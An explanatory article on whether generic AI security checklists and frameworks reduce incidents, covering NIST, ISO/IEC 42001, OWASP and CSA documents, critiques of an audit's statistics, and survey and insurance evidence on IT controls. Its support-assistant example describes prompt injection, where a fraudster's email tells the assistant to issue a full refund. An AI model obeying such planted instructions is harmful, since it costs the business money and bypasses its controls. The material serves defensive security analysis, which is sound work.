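# Do generic AI security checklists reduce incidents, and what makes a control specific enough for AI systems?

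## What is an AI security checklist, and what makes one generic?

An AI security checklist is a list of measures for protecting a system that uses AI. An organisation marks each measure as present or absent. Such lists grew out of ordinary computer security, where buyers and auditors have relied on them for decades, and they now cover chatbots, coding tools and software that acts on a company's behalf. Critics object that many are too general to protect systems whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Whether the critics are right depends partly on evidence about security failures and partly on what "generic" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

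### The basic vocabulary

The items on a checklist are controls. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. A permission limit is a control, and so is a weekly review of logs. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its glossary entry for *security control* includes the definition "a protection measure for a system". A wider definition, in the entry for *security control and privacy control*, includes policies, procedures and organisational structures. Under the wider definition, a written policy and software that enforces it both count as controls, and each may get one tick on a checklist.

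A framework is a published structure of goals and practices for managing risk, and checklist items often come from one. A baseline is a starting set of controls expected of every system of a given kind. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Organisations then adapt the baseline. They may apply an overlay, which is a set of changes that fits a baseline to one technology or use. They also fill in organisation-defined parameters, which are blanks in the standard wording. For example, an agency might replace "organization-defined frequency" with "every 30 days".

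An incident is an event that harms or endangers a system or its data. If an attacker emails a malicious instruction to an AI system and the system does not follow it, some researchers count that as an incident and others do not, so incident totals from different studies may not be comparable.

### What the lists look like and who uses them

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and, more recently, for AI. Two of the controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) read:

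- "Establish, document and maintain baseline requirements for securing applications."
- "Establish security boundaries for agents."

Agents, in this context, are AI systems that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. Two more lines come from Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI Security Checklist*, which a large seller of security products wrote for businesses:

- "Give agents the narrowest authority needed for the task."
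- "Test rollback for every high-impact AI-driven action before deployment." (Rollback means undoing the action.)

Palo Alto Networks recommends using its checklist to review system designs, assess vendors, approve systems before launch, plan mock attacks, and check every quarter that controls still work. These tasks involve different people. A buyer sends a questionnaire to competing vendors and compares their answers, while an internal board decides whether a project can go live. Cyber insurers also commonly ask applicants about their controls before offering terms.

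Auditors also use the lists, and some publishers offer both self-assessment and outside audits. The CSA's questionnaire for AI systems has 320 questions, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). A vendor can answer them itself and submit the result to the CSA's registry, or go further and get certified by an outside auditor. Publishers are still releasing new lists. ISACA's *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from a professional body for IT auditors, includes a "secure-by-default checklist". The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit whose controls for ordinary IT are widely used, has applied them to agents in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide*.

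### Where the items come from

Most enterprise lists draw on one or more of four documents.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, of which security is one. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023 and is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The page also lists a July 2024 companion profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Not all of the revision concerns security. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) notes that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

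ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) contains the standard's full text and lists controls in one of its annexes. Organisations can seek certification against the standard. BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026), the British and European edition, has no technical differences.

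The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious security risks for software that uses large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. OWASP is a non-profit community that produces free guidance on software security. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August, with attack scenarios and suggested remedies for each risk. The contributors ranked the risks by expert judgement, which OWASP says they tested against thousands of real-world incidents.

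The AI Controls Matrix, the source of the two CSA lines above, is the only one of the four that is mainly a catalogue of controls. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas. Bregkou describes it as a superset of the CSA's older matrix for cloud computing, with one new subject area, model security, which has 13 controls.

These are different kinds of document, and the CSA's own comparison gives a rough idea of how much they differ. Bregkou reports no gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and 145 of the matrix's 247 objectives. For the NIST framework and its generative AI profile together, the figure is 18, and another 110 objectives have no counterpart. Bregkou explains that the NIST texts are risk frameworks, which leave infrastructure security to other publications by design. Since the CSA wrote both the matrix and the comparison, the counts measure how closely each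 document matches the CSA's list, not its quality. They also show how much work is left to whoever writes the checklist. An author who starts from the matrix can copy controls out of it. One who starts from the NIST framework has to work out which controls would serve a stated goal, and one who starts from the OWASP list has to turn each risk into a measure against it.

### An example: the support assistant

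An online shop might use an AI assistant to answer customer email. Its software sends text to a language model that a vendor runs, and the model returns text. The shop has not trained its own model.

For each email, the shop's software builds the model's input from the shop's standing instructions (the tone to take, the returns policy and when a refund is due), the customer's message, and any order records the assistant has looked up. The assistant has three tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply. It can access customers' names, addresses and purchase histories. Staff handle the cases the assistant passes on.

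The tools make this assistant an AI agent. When a refund seems due, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to refund $40 on a particular order. The shop's software makes the payment and returns the result to the model as text. The model may then use another tool or reply to the customer. CIS uses "agent layer" to mean the part of a system where this planning, tool use and multi-step work happens.

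A language model may also be non-deterministic, meaning it can give different answers to the same input. If a customer sends the same complaint about a broken kettle twice, the assistant might issue a refund the first time and ask for a photograph the second. One successful trial therefore shows much less about the assistant than about a conventional refund form, which gives the same result whenever someone enters the same details.

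The 2026 OWASP list is a convenient guide to what could go wrong. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, names all ten risks. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. For example, a fraudster could end an email by saying that a manager has already approved a full refund and that the assistant should pay it at once. The second is sensitive information disclosure. For example, the assistant might send one customer's address to another person who quotes the right order number.

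Excessive agency, third on the list, means an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The shop would have this problem if its refund tool accepted any amount on any order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this risk rose from sixth place in the previous edition. Excessive agency also makes the other risks worse, because the fraudster's email costs the shop money only if the refund tool issues the refund.

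Several of the remaining risks apply in less dramatic ways. The assistant might promise a returns period that the shop does not offer (misinformation). A flood of long emails might run up the vendor's bill (unbounded consumption). The standing instructions might leak, including the rule for when the shop refunds without proof (hidden context exposure). SC Media relays OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders could discover such text and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. At least one item, "vector and embedding weaknesses", does not apply, because it concerns the searchable document stores that some assistants consult, and this assistant has none.

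### Three meanings of "generic"

Sometimes "generic" means written for any IT system. The standard example is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that is mandatory for US federal systems and covers everything from access control to supply chains. NIST offer it for use in "any organization or system that processes, stores, or transmits information". The CSA's line about baseline requirements for applications is just as broad, and the shop could tick it for its website alone. These controls still matter for AI because an AI system is also an IT system. For example, a thief with a staff member's password could issue refunds without using the assistant.

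In a second sense, a control or framework is generic if it concerns AI but no particular use of it. NIST describes the AI Risk Management Framework as "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of every size and type. The control "Establish security boundaries for agents" would suit the support assistant, but it doesn't mention refunds and would equally suit an agent that trades bonds or one that books hospital appointments.

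Critics may also use "generic" to mean that a control lacks a setting or a test. A setting is a particular value or rule, such as a maximum refund, and a test is a procedure whose result could show that the control has failed. "Give agents the narrowest authority needed for the task" is sound advice, but it includes neither. One shop's payment software might refuse any refund above $50, while another shop has only told its model, in the standing instructions, to be careful with money. Both shops could honestly tick this item, and a buyer or insurer who saw only the completed checklists could not tell them apart.

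It would be unfair to judge every list by its shortest lines, because publishers sometimes leave the detail to the user on purpose or put it in a companion document. ISO/IEC state that their standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and let organisations choose processes that suit their own uses of AI. Under the five words about boundaries for agents, the Cloud Security Alliance tell auditors to ask for a list of each agent's role, the software interfaces it can call and the actions it may take. Auditors should then check that technical barriers enforce those limits, and inspect the logs for unauthorised actions. Such an audit would probably expose the shop that relied on a request to be careful, while a yes-or-no questionnaire probably would not. The shop would still have to choose its own refund limit, because even the auditors' version doesn't set one.

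The three meanings vary independently, as the following controls show. The first two are the CSA's, and the others are invented for illustration.

| Control | Fits any IT system? | Fits any AI system or agent? | Lacks a setting or test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline requirements for securing applications (Cloud Security Alliance) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security boundaries for agents (Cloud Security Alliance) | No | Yes | Yes |
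| Lock an account after five failed logins; try it monthly on a dummy account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the support assistant's refunds to reasonable amounts | No | No | Yes |
| The refund tool rejects any request above $50; submit one for $51 after every software change | No | No | No |

People tend to overlook the fourth row. A shop can write a control that applies to its own assistant and mentions refunds, but that no one could check.

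"Generic" in any of these senses differs from "basic". A basic control is elementary, usually cheap, and long familiar to security staff, but it can still be quite specific. For example, the login page for the shop's refund console might reject any password shorter than 15 characters. That rule specifies a component and a value, and anyone can test it in a minute by trying a shorter password. By contrast, "use advanced behavioural analytics across all AI workflows" sounds sophisticated but specifies no setting or test. The difference matters when someone blames a checklist for an incident. If the shop lost money because a staff account had a weak password, the missing control was basic, but it may have been an exact requirement on the shop's checklist that nobody followed.

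## Why do critics say AI frameworks are too generic to secure a system?

Critics who call AI frameworks generic are mostly complaining about missing settings and tests. They argue that an organisation could follow such a document to the letter and still run an insecure system. The most detailed attempt to show this is *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a line-by-line audit of three documents:

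- the NIST AI Risk Management Framework;
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator; and
- the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which covers human oversight, privacy and fairness as well as technical safety.

The audit produced a useful list of vague passages. It also produced some striking percentages, which don't measure what they appear to measure.

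### How the audit worked

Five researchers from government, industry and universities read the documents independently. They logged every "security concern", meaning any recommendation or policy that could weaken security if an organisation followed it exactly as written, for instance by exposing sensitive data. They kept only the concerns that all five agreed on.

The team calculated Krippendorff's alpha to check how consistently the five had judged the text. This statistic equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The scores were 0.84 for the UK toolkit, 0.88 for the NIST framework and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the usual threshold of 0.8. These scores show that the five shared an idea of what counts as a concern, but not that their judgments were correct.

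Four outside experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious. The team required at least three of them to support a concern, and dropped 12 after the review. The experts also corrected some of the researchers' initial judgements. For example, the researchers had considered the UK regulator's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, but came to accept that an organisation could record each consultation for an auditor to check.

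*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports 136 concerns in all, which the team sorted by root cause:

- **Under-defined process** (60 concerns): the text lacks instructions that an organisation would need for a secure implementation.
- **Ambiguous specification** (33): the wording is so vague that two readers could reasonably do different things.
- **Data vulnerability** (31): following the text could lead to a breach or expose sensitive data.
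- **Unenforceable control** (12): nobody could enforce the control without rewording it.

Missing instructions and vague wording account for 93 of the audit's 136 concerns, about two-thirds. To that extent, the audit supports the complaint that the frameworks are too generic.

Some of the passages are easy to fault. The NIST text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the researchers point out that two developers could interpret the phrase very differently. The online shop from the previous section could set its limit for automatic refunds at $50 or $5,000, and either would fit the wording. In section 2.2 of the UK toolkit, the regulator recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias without saying what those are.

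Other objections concern whether a step is required rather than how detailed it is. For example, the researchers object that Section 1.3 of the toolkit recommends mapping how data flows through a system but doesn't require it. An organisation can understand this advice and still decline to follow it. Making the step mandatory might improve security, but it would not make the instruction more specific.

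The team also used the term "security concern" quite broadly. It faulted section 2.7 of the toolkit, which calls for information that is "easily accessible and easy to understand", because the phrase sets no benchmark. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but a confusing privacy notice does not give an attacker access to a system. As examples of the risks, the team cited a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car and poor treatment advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology, neither of which was a security breach. Two other examples, the 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem and the 2016 abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, happened before any of the three documents existed, so they cannot show what happens to an organisation that follows one.

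### What the percentages measure

The team gave each concern a risk score by multiplying its probability, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), by its severity, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). For example, a "likely" concern (4) with "critical" consequences (3) scores 12 out of 20. The "risk severity index", which summarises each document's scores, is 10.54 for the NIST framework, 10.10 for the UK toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI. The researchers turned judgements into numbers, so a "likely" event scores twice as much as a "seldom" one even though nobody measured how often either occurs.

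The most quotable findings come from a different index, the "compliance-security gap percentage". According to *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", and 80% of the UK toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. Readers are likely to take the NIST figure to mean that someone listed the risks to AI systems and found that the framework addressed fewer than a third of them.

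The "gap" percentage is the number of concerns rated high or extremely high divided by the number of all concerns found. Each concern is a fault that the researchers saw in the text, so the percentage shows what share of the faults are serious and leaves out the risks that a document handles well. It can rise when a document improves. If the UK regulator fixed all 11 of the toolkit's medium-risk concerns, only the 19 more serious ones would remain, and the "gap" would grow to 100%.

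The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share | Published "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| UK AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |

Different cut-offs for "high" may explain the mismatch. But the paper's discussion gives yet another figure for NIST, 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the results for NIST and ALTAI. On the counts above, the three documents have almost identical results, and the UK toolkit no longer comes last.

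Two other indices have similar problems. The "root cause vulnerability score" is each cause's share of a document's total risk score. These shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. ALTAI has concerns under three causes and averages 0.33, while the other two documents have four causes and average 0.25. Any document with three causes would average 0.33, but the paper treats ALTAI's higher figure as a sign of concentrated weakness.

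The "attack vector potential index" is meant to measure exposure to attack. The team calculated it by multiplying each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adding the results. In practice, the index measures how concentrated the concerns are under one cause. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares gives the published values of 0.29 for NIST, 0.30 for the UK toolkit and 0.51 for ALTAI. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes. A document with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the maximum.

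The vague passages are still vague, and readers can look them up to judge whether the researchers were right. But a board paper or sales pitch should not cite the percentages as evidence that AI frameworks leave most risks uncovered.

### The older study behind the method

The method and the four root causes come from *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020). Six researchers audited three US standards: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting federal tax information, the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and a critical infrastructure standard for the electric grid (CIP 007-6). These standards are much closer to checklists than the AI documents are. Organisations must comply with them, and violating the grid standard can bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

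Stevens and colleagues found 148 issues, then asked four experts who worked with the standards to assess 49 of the issues. The experts could confirm an issue from experience, call it plausible, or reject it.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
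| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

This is stronger evidence than a close reading alone. The two experts on the tax rules were New York City officials with administrator access who could look for the problems on their own network. Many of the issues also fit the critics' complaint. For example, the payment card standard required companies to correct weaknesses found in mock attacks, but it set no deadline and made nobody responsible. One assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assigned one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

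The grid results show the risk of reading any document in isolation. The expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of the nine issues put to him. He explained that other documents in the same series help to protect the systems concerned. The same objection applies to the 2025 audit, which also took each text alone and assumed that organisations followed it perfectly. As Bregkou noted, NIST's AI texts leave infrastructure security to other publications. A company that uses the AI framework alongside NIST's general catalogue of security controls therefore has more protection than an audit of the framework alone would suggest.

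More detail also does not always make a rule better. Several of the issues that Stevens and colleagues found were in precise rules. The tax authority made organisations change passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write passwords down. It also told organisations to check the destruction of every third piece of electronic media, regardless of how much data each piece could hold. Under the payment card standard, assessors ran extra checks on companies that used certain optional safeguards, so a company could avoid those checks by not having the safeguards. An auditor could test compliance with each of these rules, but the rules were out of date, measured the wrong thing or rewarded the wrong behaviour.

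Neither audit measured incidents. A count of concerns shows where a text might fail to protect an organisation, but not how often that happens, or whether organisations that follow the text suffer fewer breaches than those that don't. Stevens and colleagues mention that auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. The case shows that certified companies can suffer breaches, but testing whether certification makes a breach less likely requires outcome studies, which compare many organisations.

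### Did anyone mean these documents to be checklists?

NIST could reply that it makes little sense for the 2025 audit to fault the Playbook for failing as a list of mandatory security controls. The audit's NIST results are labelled "AI RMF 1.0 Playbook", and the Playbook is a companion to the framework that suggests actions. The framework itself is voluntary, and organisations may use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. NIST's website describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and NIST adds elsewhere that it is not a "one-size-fits-all resource".

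The audit team largely concedes the point, accepting that the UK toolkit and ALTAI exist to protect rights and promote trustworthy AI. It criticises the "mismatch" between what the three documents cover and what organisations expect of them, and does not claim that any document fails at its original purpose. This criticism is more reasonable than the percentages suggest, but it depends on organisations using these texts as security guides. The team cites other literature to say that many do, but did not survey users itself.

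There are good reasons to think auditors may use general guidance as a checklist, even when it wasn't written as one. NIST also told Stevens and colleagues that nobody had intended compliance programmes as audit checklists, yet all four of their experts had seen auditors go through a standard line by line. When the researchers reported their findings on the tax rules to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a public register of software flaws, it replied that the rules were never meant to be detailed enough to direct secure coding. But the New York officials said auditors were using them to check individual firewall settings.

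The law can also turn voluntary guidance into a test for legal protection. Choi (2025) explains in *NIST's Software UnStandards* that a 2018 Ohio statute protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate security controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That framework covers ordinary IT security, and NIST has a separate one for AI. Still, a business that can defend itself in court by pointing to a framework has good reason to treat it as a checklist and keep a record of each completed item.

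Publishers cannot control how auditors, insurers and legislators use their documents, but they can assume that some readers will tick off every line and say plainly which lines are unsuitable for that. Stevens and colleagues recommend that standards writers plan for checklist use from the start.

### Frameworks that leave out the attacker

Another criticism is that the NIST AI framework "is not threat-specific" and may not show clearly how an attacker could get around existing defences. This comes from *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which looks at how developers of the most advanced AI models could borrow from computer security. The paper still broadly favours the framework and recommends starting with it.

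The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The shop could sensibly appoint someone to be responsible for the support assistant, write down its purpose, track customer complaints and review the results every month. It might still never consider that a customer's email could contain instructions for the model. If the shop started with what an attacker could do, it would find that problem almost at once, because email is the one thing that any outsider can send to the assistant.

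For this reason, Ee and colleagues wanted organisations to combine the framework with a threat-based approach, which starts from the methods attackers use. One resource for this is MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Ee and colleagues also wanted a detailed catalogue of controls for advanced AI, comparable to NIST's list of more than 1,000 controls for ordinary systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has since met part of that need, although it is not specific to the most advanced models.

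The same paper contains a good defence of generality. A threat-based list works well against known techniques but less well against new ones. Clear responsibilities, access controls and monitoring can help against unfamiliar attacks, and they stay useful as the technology changes. Ee and colleagues also suggest that a framework built around outcomes can help users avoid "checklist compliance", because users must check whether they achieved a result, not merely whether they completed a task. In ordinary computer security, NIST and industry groups have added more detailed profiles to a general framework for uses including manufacturing and elections. A general document may be a reasonable foundation if somebody adds this kind of detail.

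Threat lists are also criticized as incomplete. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP lists and a NIST catalogue of attacks each cover "only slices" of the problem. This is weak evidence about the other frameworks, because Cisco sells security products and was launching its own framework, the only one to get full marks in the report's comparison. A longer list of attacks would help the shop see what a refund limit is for, but the shop would still have to set the limit.

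### Compliance without tests

Even a well-written requirement does little if nobody checks whether it works. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on consultations with more than 20 experts, raises this as its main concern about assessment. It notes that standards and frameworks for AI security have multiplied, but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. The experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the priorities by importance.

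Several of the people behind the agenda disclose a financial interest in it. Three of them, including two co-founders, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. They acknowledge that the recommendations match Irregular's services and could expand its market. RAND, the research institute whose staff co-wrote the agenda, showed these disclosures to independent reviewers before they examined it for bias. Such a review can catch a slanted method, but the ranking is still a set of expert opinions, not evidence that more auditing would reduce incidents.

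The argument about wording is easier to judge on its merits. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a standard that requires a developer to "adequately protect" a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. They would replace this with technical controls that have measurable properties, such as encryption, access controls and separation between networks. Likewise, a standard for monitoring should state how quickly a system must detect a problem, how many false alarms are tolerable and how much activity it must cover. The shop would then have to decide how soon it needs to notice a fraudulent refund and how many honest customers it is willing to delay.

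Numbers like these can go out of date. Gekker and colleagues call for regular review of standards, and for guidance on threats that the current requirements don't cover, rather than "rigid compliance checklists that become obsolete as the threat landscape shifts". The tax authority's password rule had already become obsolete. It was exact, mandatory and easy to audit, but it left some organisations worse off than if they had chosen for themselves.

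## Do security checklists reduce incidents in ordinary IT?

Researchers have compared controls with incidents at thousands of organisations. On balance, their results suggest that common IT controls prevent some incidents, but how many is much less clear. Most of the studies rely on organisations' descriptions of their own security, and few can show whether the controls caused the difference in incidents. The best-known British figure comes from an insurance provider's comparison of two groups that probably differ in many other ways.

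### Why simple comparisons mislead

Firms with many security controls often have more incidents than firms with few, the opposite of what we would expect if the controls worked. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a national survey of Israeli businesses. After adjusting for firm size, industry and internet use, they found that each extra control was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the chance that a firm had dealt with a cyber attack in the past year.

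When firms with more security controls report more incidents, it is more likely that the incidents led to the controls than that the controls caused the incidents. A firm that loses data in March may buy monitoring software in April, and a survey in December will then record a firm with good monitoring and a recent breach. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organisations over time, found that those that suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved their adherence to five basic controls by the next measurement. Organisations with only minor incidents showed no clear change.

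The timing of security investment can reverse a study's result. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Angst and co-authors, which found that US hospitals with more security investment had more breaches. In 2014, Kwon and Johnson had separated hospitals' spending before a breach from their spending afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

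Confounding, where a third factor affects both the controls and the incidents, can also bias a comparison in either direction. Large companies attract more attackers and can afford more controls, which makes the controls look less effective than they are. A well-run security team installs more controls and also does many other helpful things that questionnaires don't cover, which makes each control look more effective than it is.

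*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on whether controls work, gives a good example of the second bias. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, can keep attackers out, but it can't recover files they have already locked. The review's explanation, which seems right, is that organisations with this control tend to be better prepared in general.

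Organisations also can't report attacks they never noticed, as the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns. If the online shop with the support assistant installs better monitoring this year, it may report more incidents next year even if attackers succeed less often.

### The Israeli survey

Gandal and colleagues tried to avoid the timing problem. Their data came from Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, which sent a questionnaire to 2,500 private businesses with more than 10 employees in 2020 and 2021. Firms had to reply, and 2,020 did. The bureau left out finance, health, education and agriculture.

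Firms answered yes or no to a list of 20 controls. The researchers singled out six as basic:

- a strong password policy;
- up-to-date systems;
- two-factor authentication;
- protection against malware, such as antivirus software;
- no software that its maker has stopped supporting; and
- encryption of data, files and email.

To separate cause from effect, the team used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but is otherwise unrelated to whether it suffers an incident. A lottery for free security software would be ideal. Winners would have more controls than losers by luck, so any later difference in incidents would be due to the software.

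The study had no random assignment, so it relied on a survey question about government guidance. In June 2017 the Israeli National Cyber Directorate published a guidance document of more than 140 pages. Firms reported whether they knew of the directorate's guidance and, if so, whether they had implemented it fully, partly or not at all. The analysis covers only the 993 firms that knew of it, of which 384 said they had implemented it fully. The question about attacks covered a period starting no earlier than 2019, so a firm that had acted promptly on the guidance would have had its controls in place before any incident it reported.

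After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, firms that claimed full implementation had 1.24 more controls than the others. Of these firms, 42% had dealt with an attack in the past year, compared with 49% of the others. The published results imply an adjusted gap of about 5.8 percentage points. If the additional controls account for the whole gap, each one cuts the chance of an incident by about 4.7 percentage points (5.8 ÷ 1.24).

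The same calculation applies to the six basic controls. Firms that claimed full implementation were 15.4 points more likely to have all six. Dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives a reduction of 38 points for a firm that implements all six.

Gandal and colleagues illustrate these results with the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue and use e-commerce and cloud services. Having all six basic controls reduces such a firm's chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Having 18 of the 20 controls instead of 13 reduces the chance from 81% to 58%.

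### How far to trust the result

The large reductions come from scaling up a small gap, which also scales up any error in that gap. The standard error for the six basic controls implies a 95% confidence interval from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The p-value is 0.09, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result passes a one-tailed test, which tests only whether controls help.

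The two estimates also describe nearly the same change, because firms with all six basic controls had 18 controls on average and the rest had 13. The estimate for moving from the lower group to the higher one is 38 points in one version of the model and 23 in the other.

The headline figure may be especially misleading for small firms, because the model subtracts the same 38 points from every firm. It gives a small firm with none of the listed risk factors a 26% chance of an incident if it lacks any of the six controls. With all six, its chance would be minus 12%, so such a firm cannot get the full 38-point improvement. Models of this type often give impossible values at the extremes, but they can still be useful for averages.

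A more basic problem is that the instrument may not be valid. The researchers treat a firm's claim to have implemented all 140 pages as a sign of vigilance, without assuming the claim is true, and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt controls. That argument is hard to accept. Suppose the shop's IT manager takes the guidance seriously, installs the recommended software and also starts phoning suppliers to confirm any change of bank details. The calls may stop a fraud, but the calculation would credit the software. If vigilant firms generally have better habits as well as more controls, the study overstates what the controls do.

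Gandal and colleagues concede that the instrument is probably imperfect, but they also worry that some firms may have implemented the guidance because they had just suffered an incident. That would make controls look less effective than they are, so the team considers its estimates conservative. However, firms' good security habits bias the estimates in the other direction, making controls look more effective than they are. The survey cannot show which bias is larger.

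Self-reporting could also exaggerate the benefit, because a firm that has just had a breach may hesitate to say it had fully implemented the government's advice.

The raw incident rates show how little the list of controls reveals by itself:

| | Claimed full implementation | Partial or no implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Has all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacks at least one | 38% | 41% |

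In both columns, firms with all six controls had more incidents than firms without them. Among firms that reported having all six, those that claimed full implementation had a rate 18 points lower than the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since many of the other firms probably added controls after an attack. It could also mean that vigilant firms run the same controls better.

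The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents. Firms were asked whether they "had to handle" any attacks, and the instructions included failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack said it had harmed them. If a control turned a disastrous breach into a failed attempt that the security team still had to handle, the survey would still record an incident, so the study can't show whether controls reduce losses.

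The team's choice of controls also affected the size of the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), used the same 993 firms but a list of four basic controls. That list included backups but left out two-factor authentication, encryption and the rule on unsupported software. Using this list, the estimated risk for large firms without a major internet presence fell from 69% to 21%. Backups are an odd part of this result, because they help a firm recover from an attack but don't prevent one. Perhaps keeping good backups is another sign of a careful firm.

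The survey is still some of the best available evidence that controls help. It covers most of a national economy and has an excellent response rate, and the researchers addressed a timing problem that most studies ignore. Its evidence that controls help is much stronger than its evidence of how much they help.

### Evidence from insurance claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. It included only studies that compared security controls with outcomes at real organisations facing real attackers. The studies' methods differed too much for the review to average their results, so it looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

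Two factors predicted incidents. The stronger was an organisation's attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider could try to get in. A company can reduce it by closing unused network connections and changing insecure default settings, known as hardening. The other was how quickly organisations install security updates, or patches. For example, the insurer Coalition found that customers running software that its maker no longer supported, and so no longer patched, were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

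Part of a company's exposure to attack comes from its size, which security controls cannot change. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%.

Several of the review's most striking numbers come from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) by Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker that asks clients hundreds of questions about their security. Its analysts matched the answers with a year of US claims, including notices of events that caused no insured loss. They calculated each control's "signal strength" by dividing the claim rate among firms that lacked it by the rate among firms that had it. If 6% of firms without a control and 3% of firms with it made a claim, its signal strength would be 2.

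| Control | What the client said yes to | Signal strength | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Tools enforce and reapply configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access management | A tool manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Patching, high severity | Target of seven days or less | 2.19 | 24% |
| Training | Test phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
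| Patching, critical severity | Target of seven days or less | 1.57 | 53% |

A signal strength of 5.58 means that firms with the hardening control were 82% less likely to have a claim or notice. But nearly every client had this control, so the figure depends on the 4% that didn't, and a company without such a common control is probably behind in other ways too.

The patching results suggest something similar. Probably only very disciplined companies try to fix "high severity" flaws within a week, and their discipline helps them in many other ways. It would be strange if fixing these flaws quickly gave more protection than quickly fixing "critical" flaws, which are one step more dangerous.

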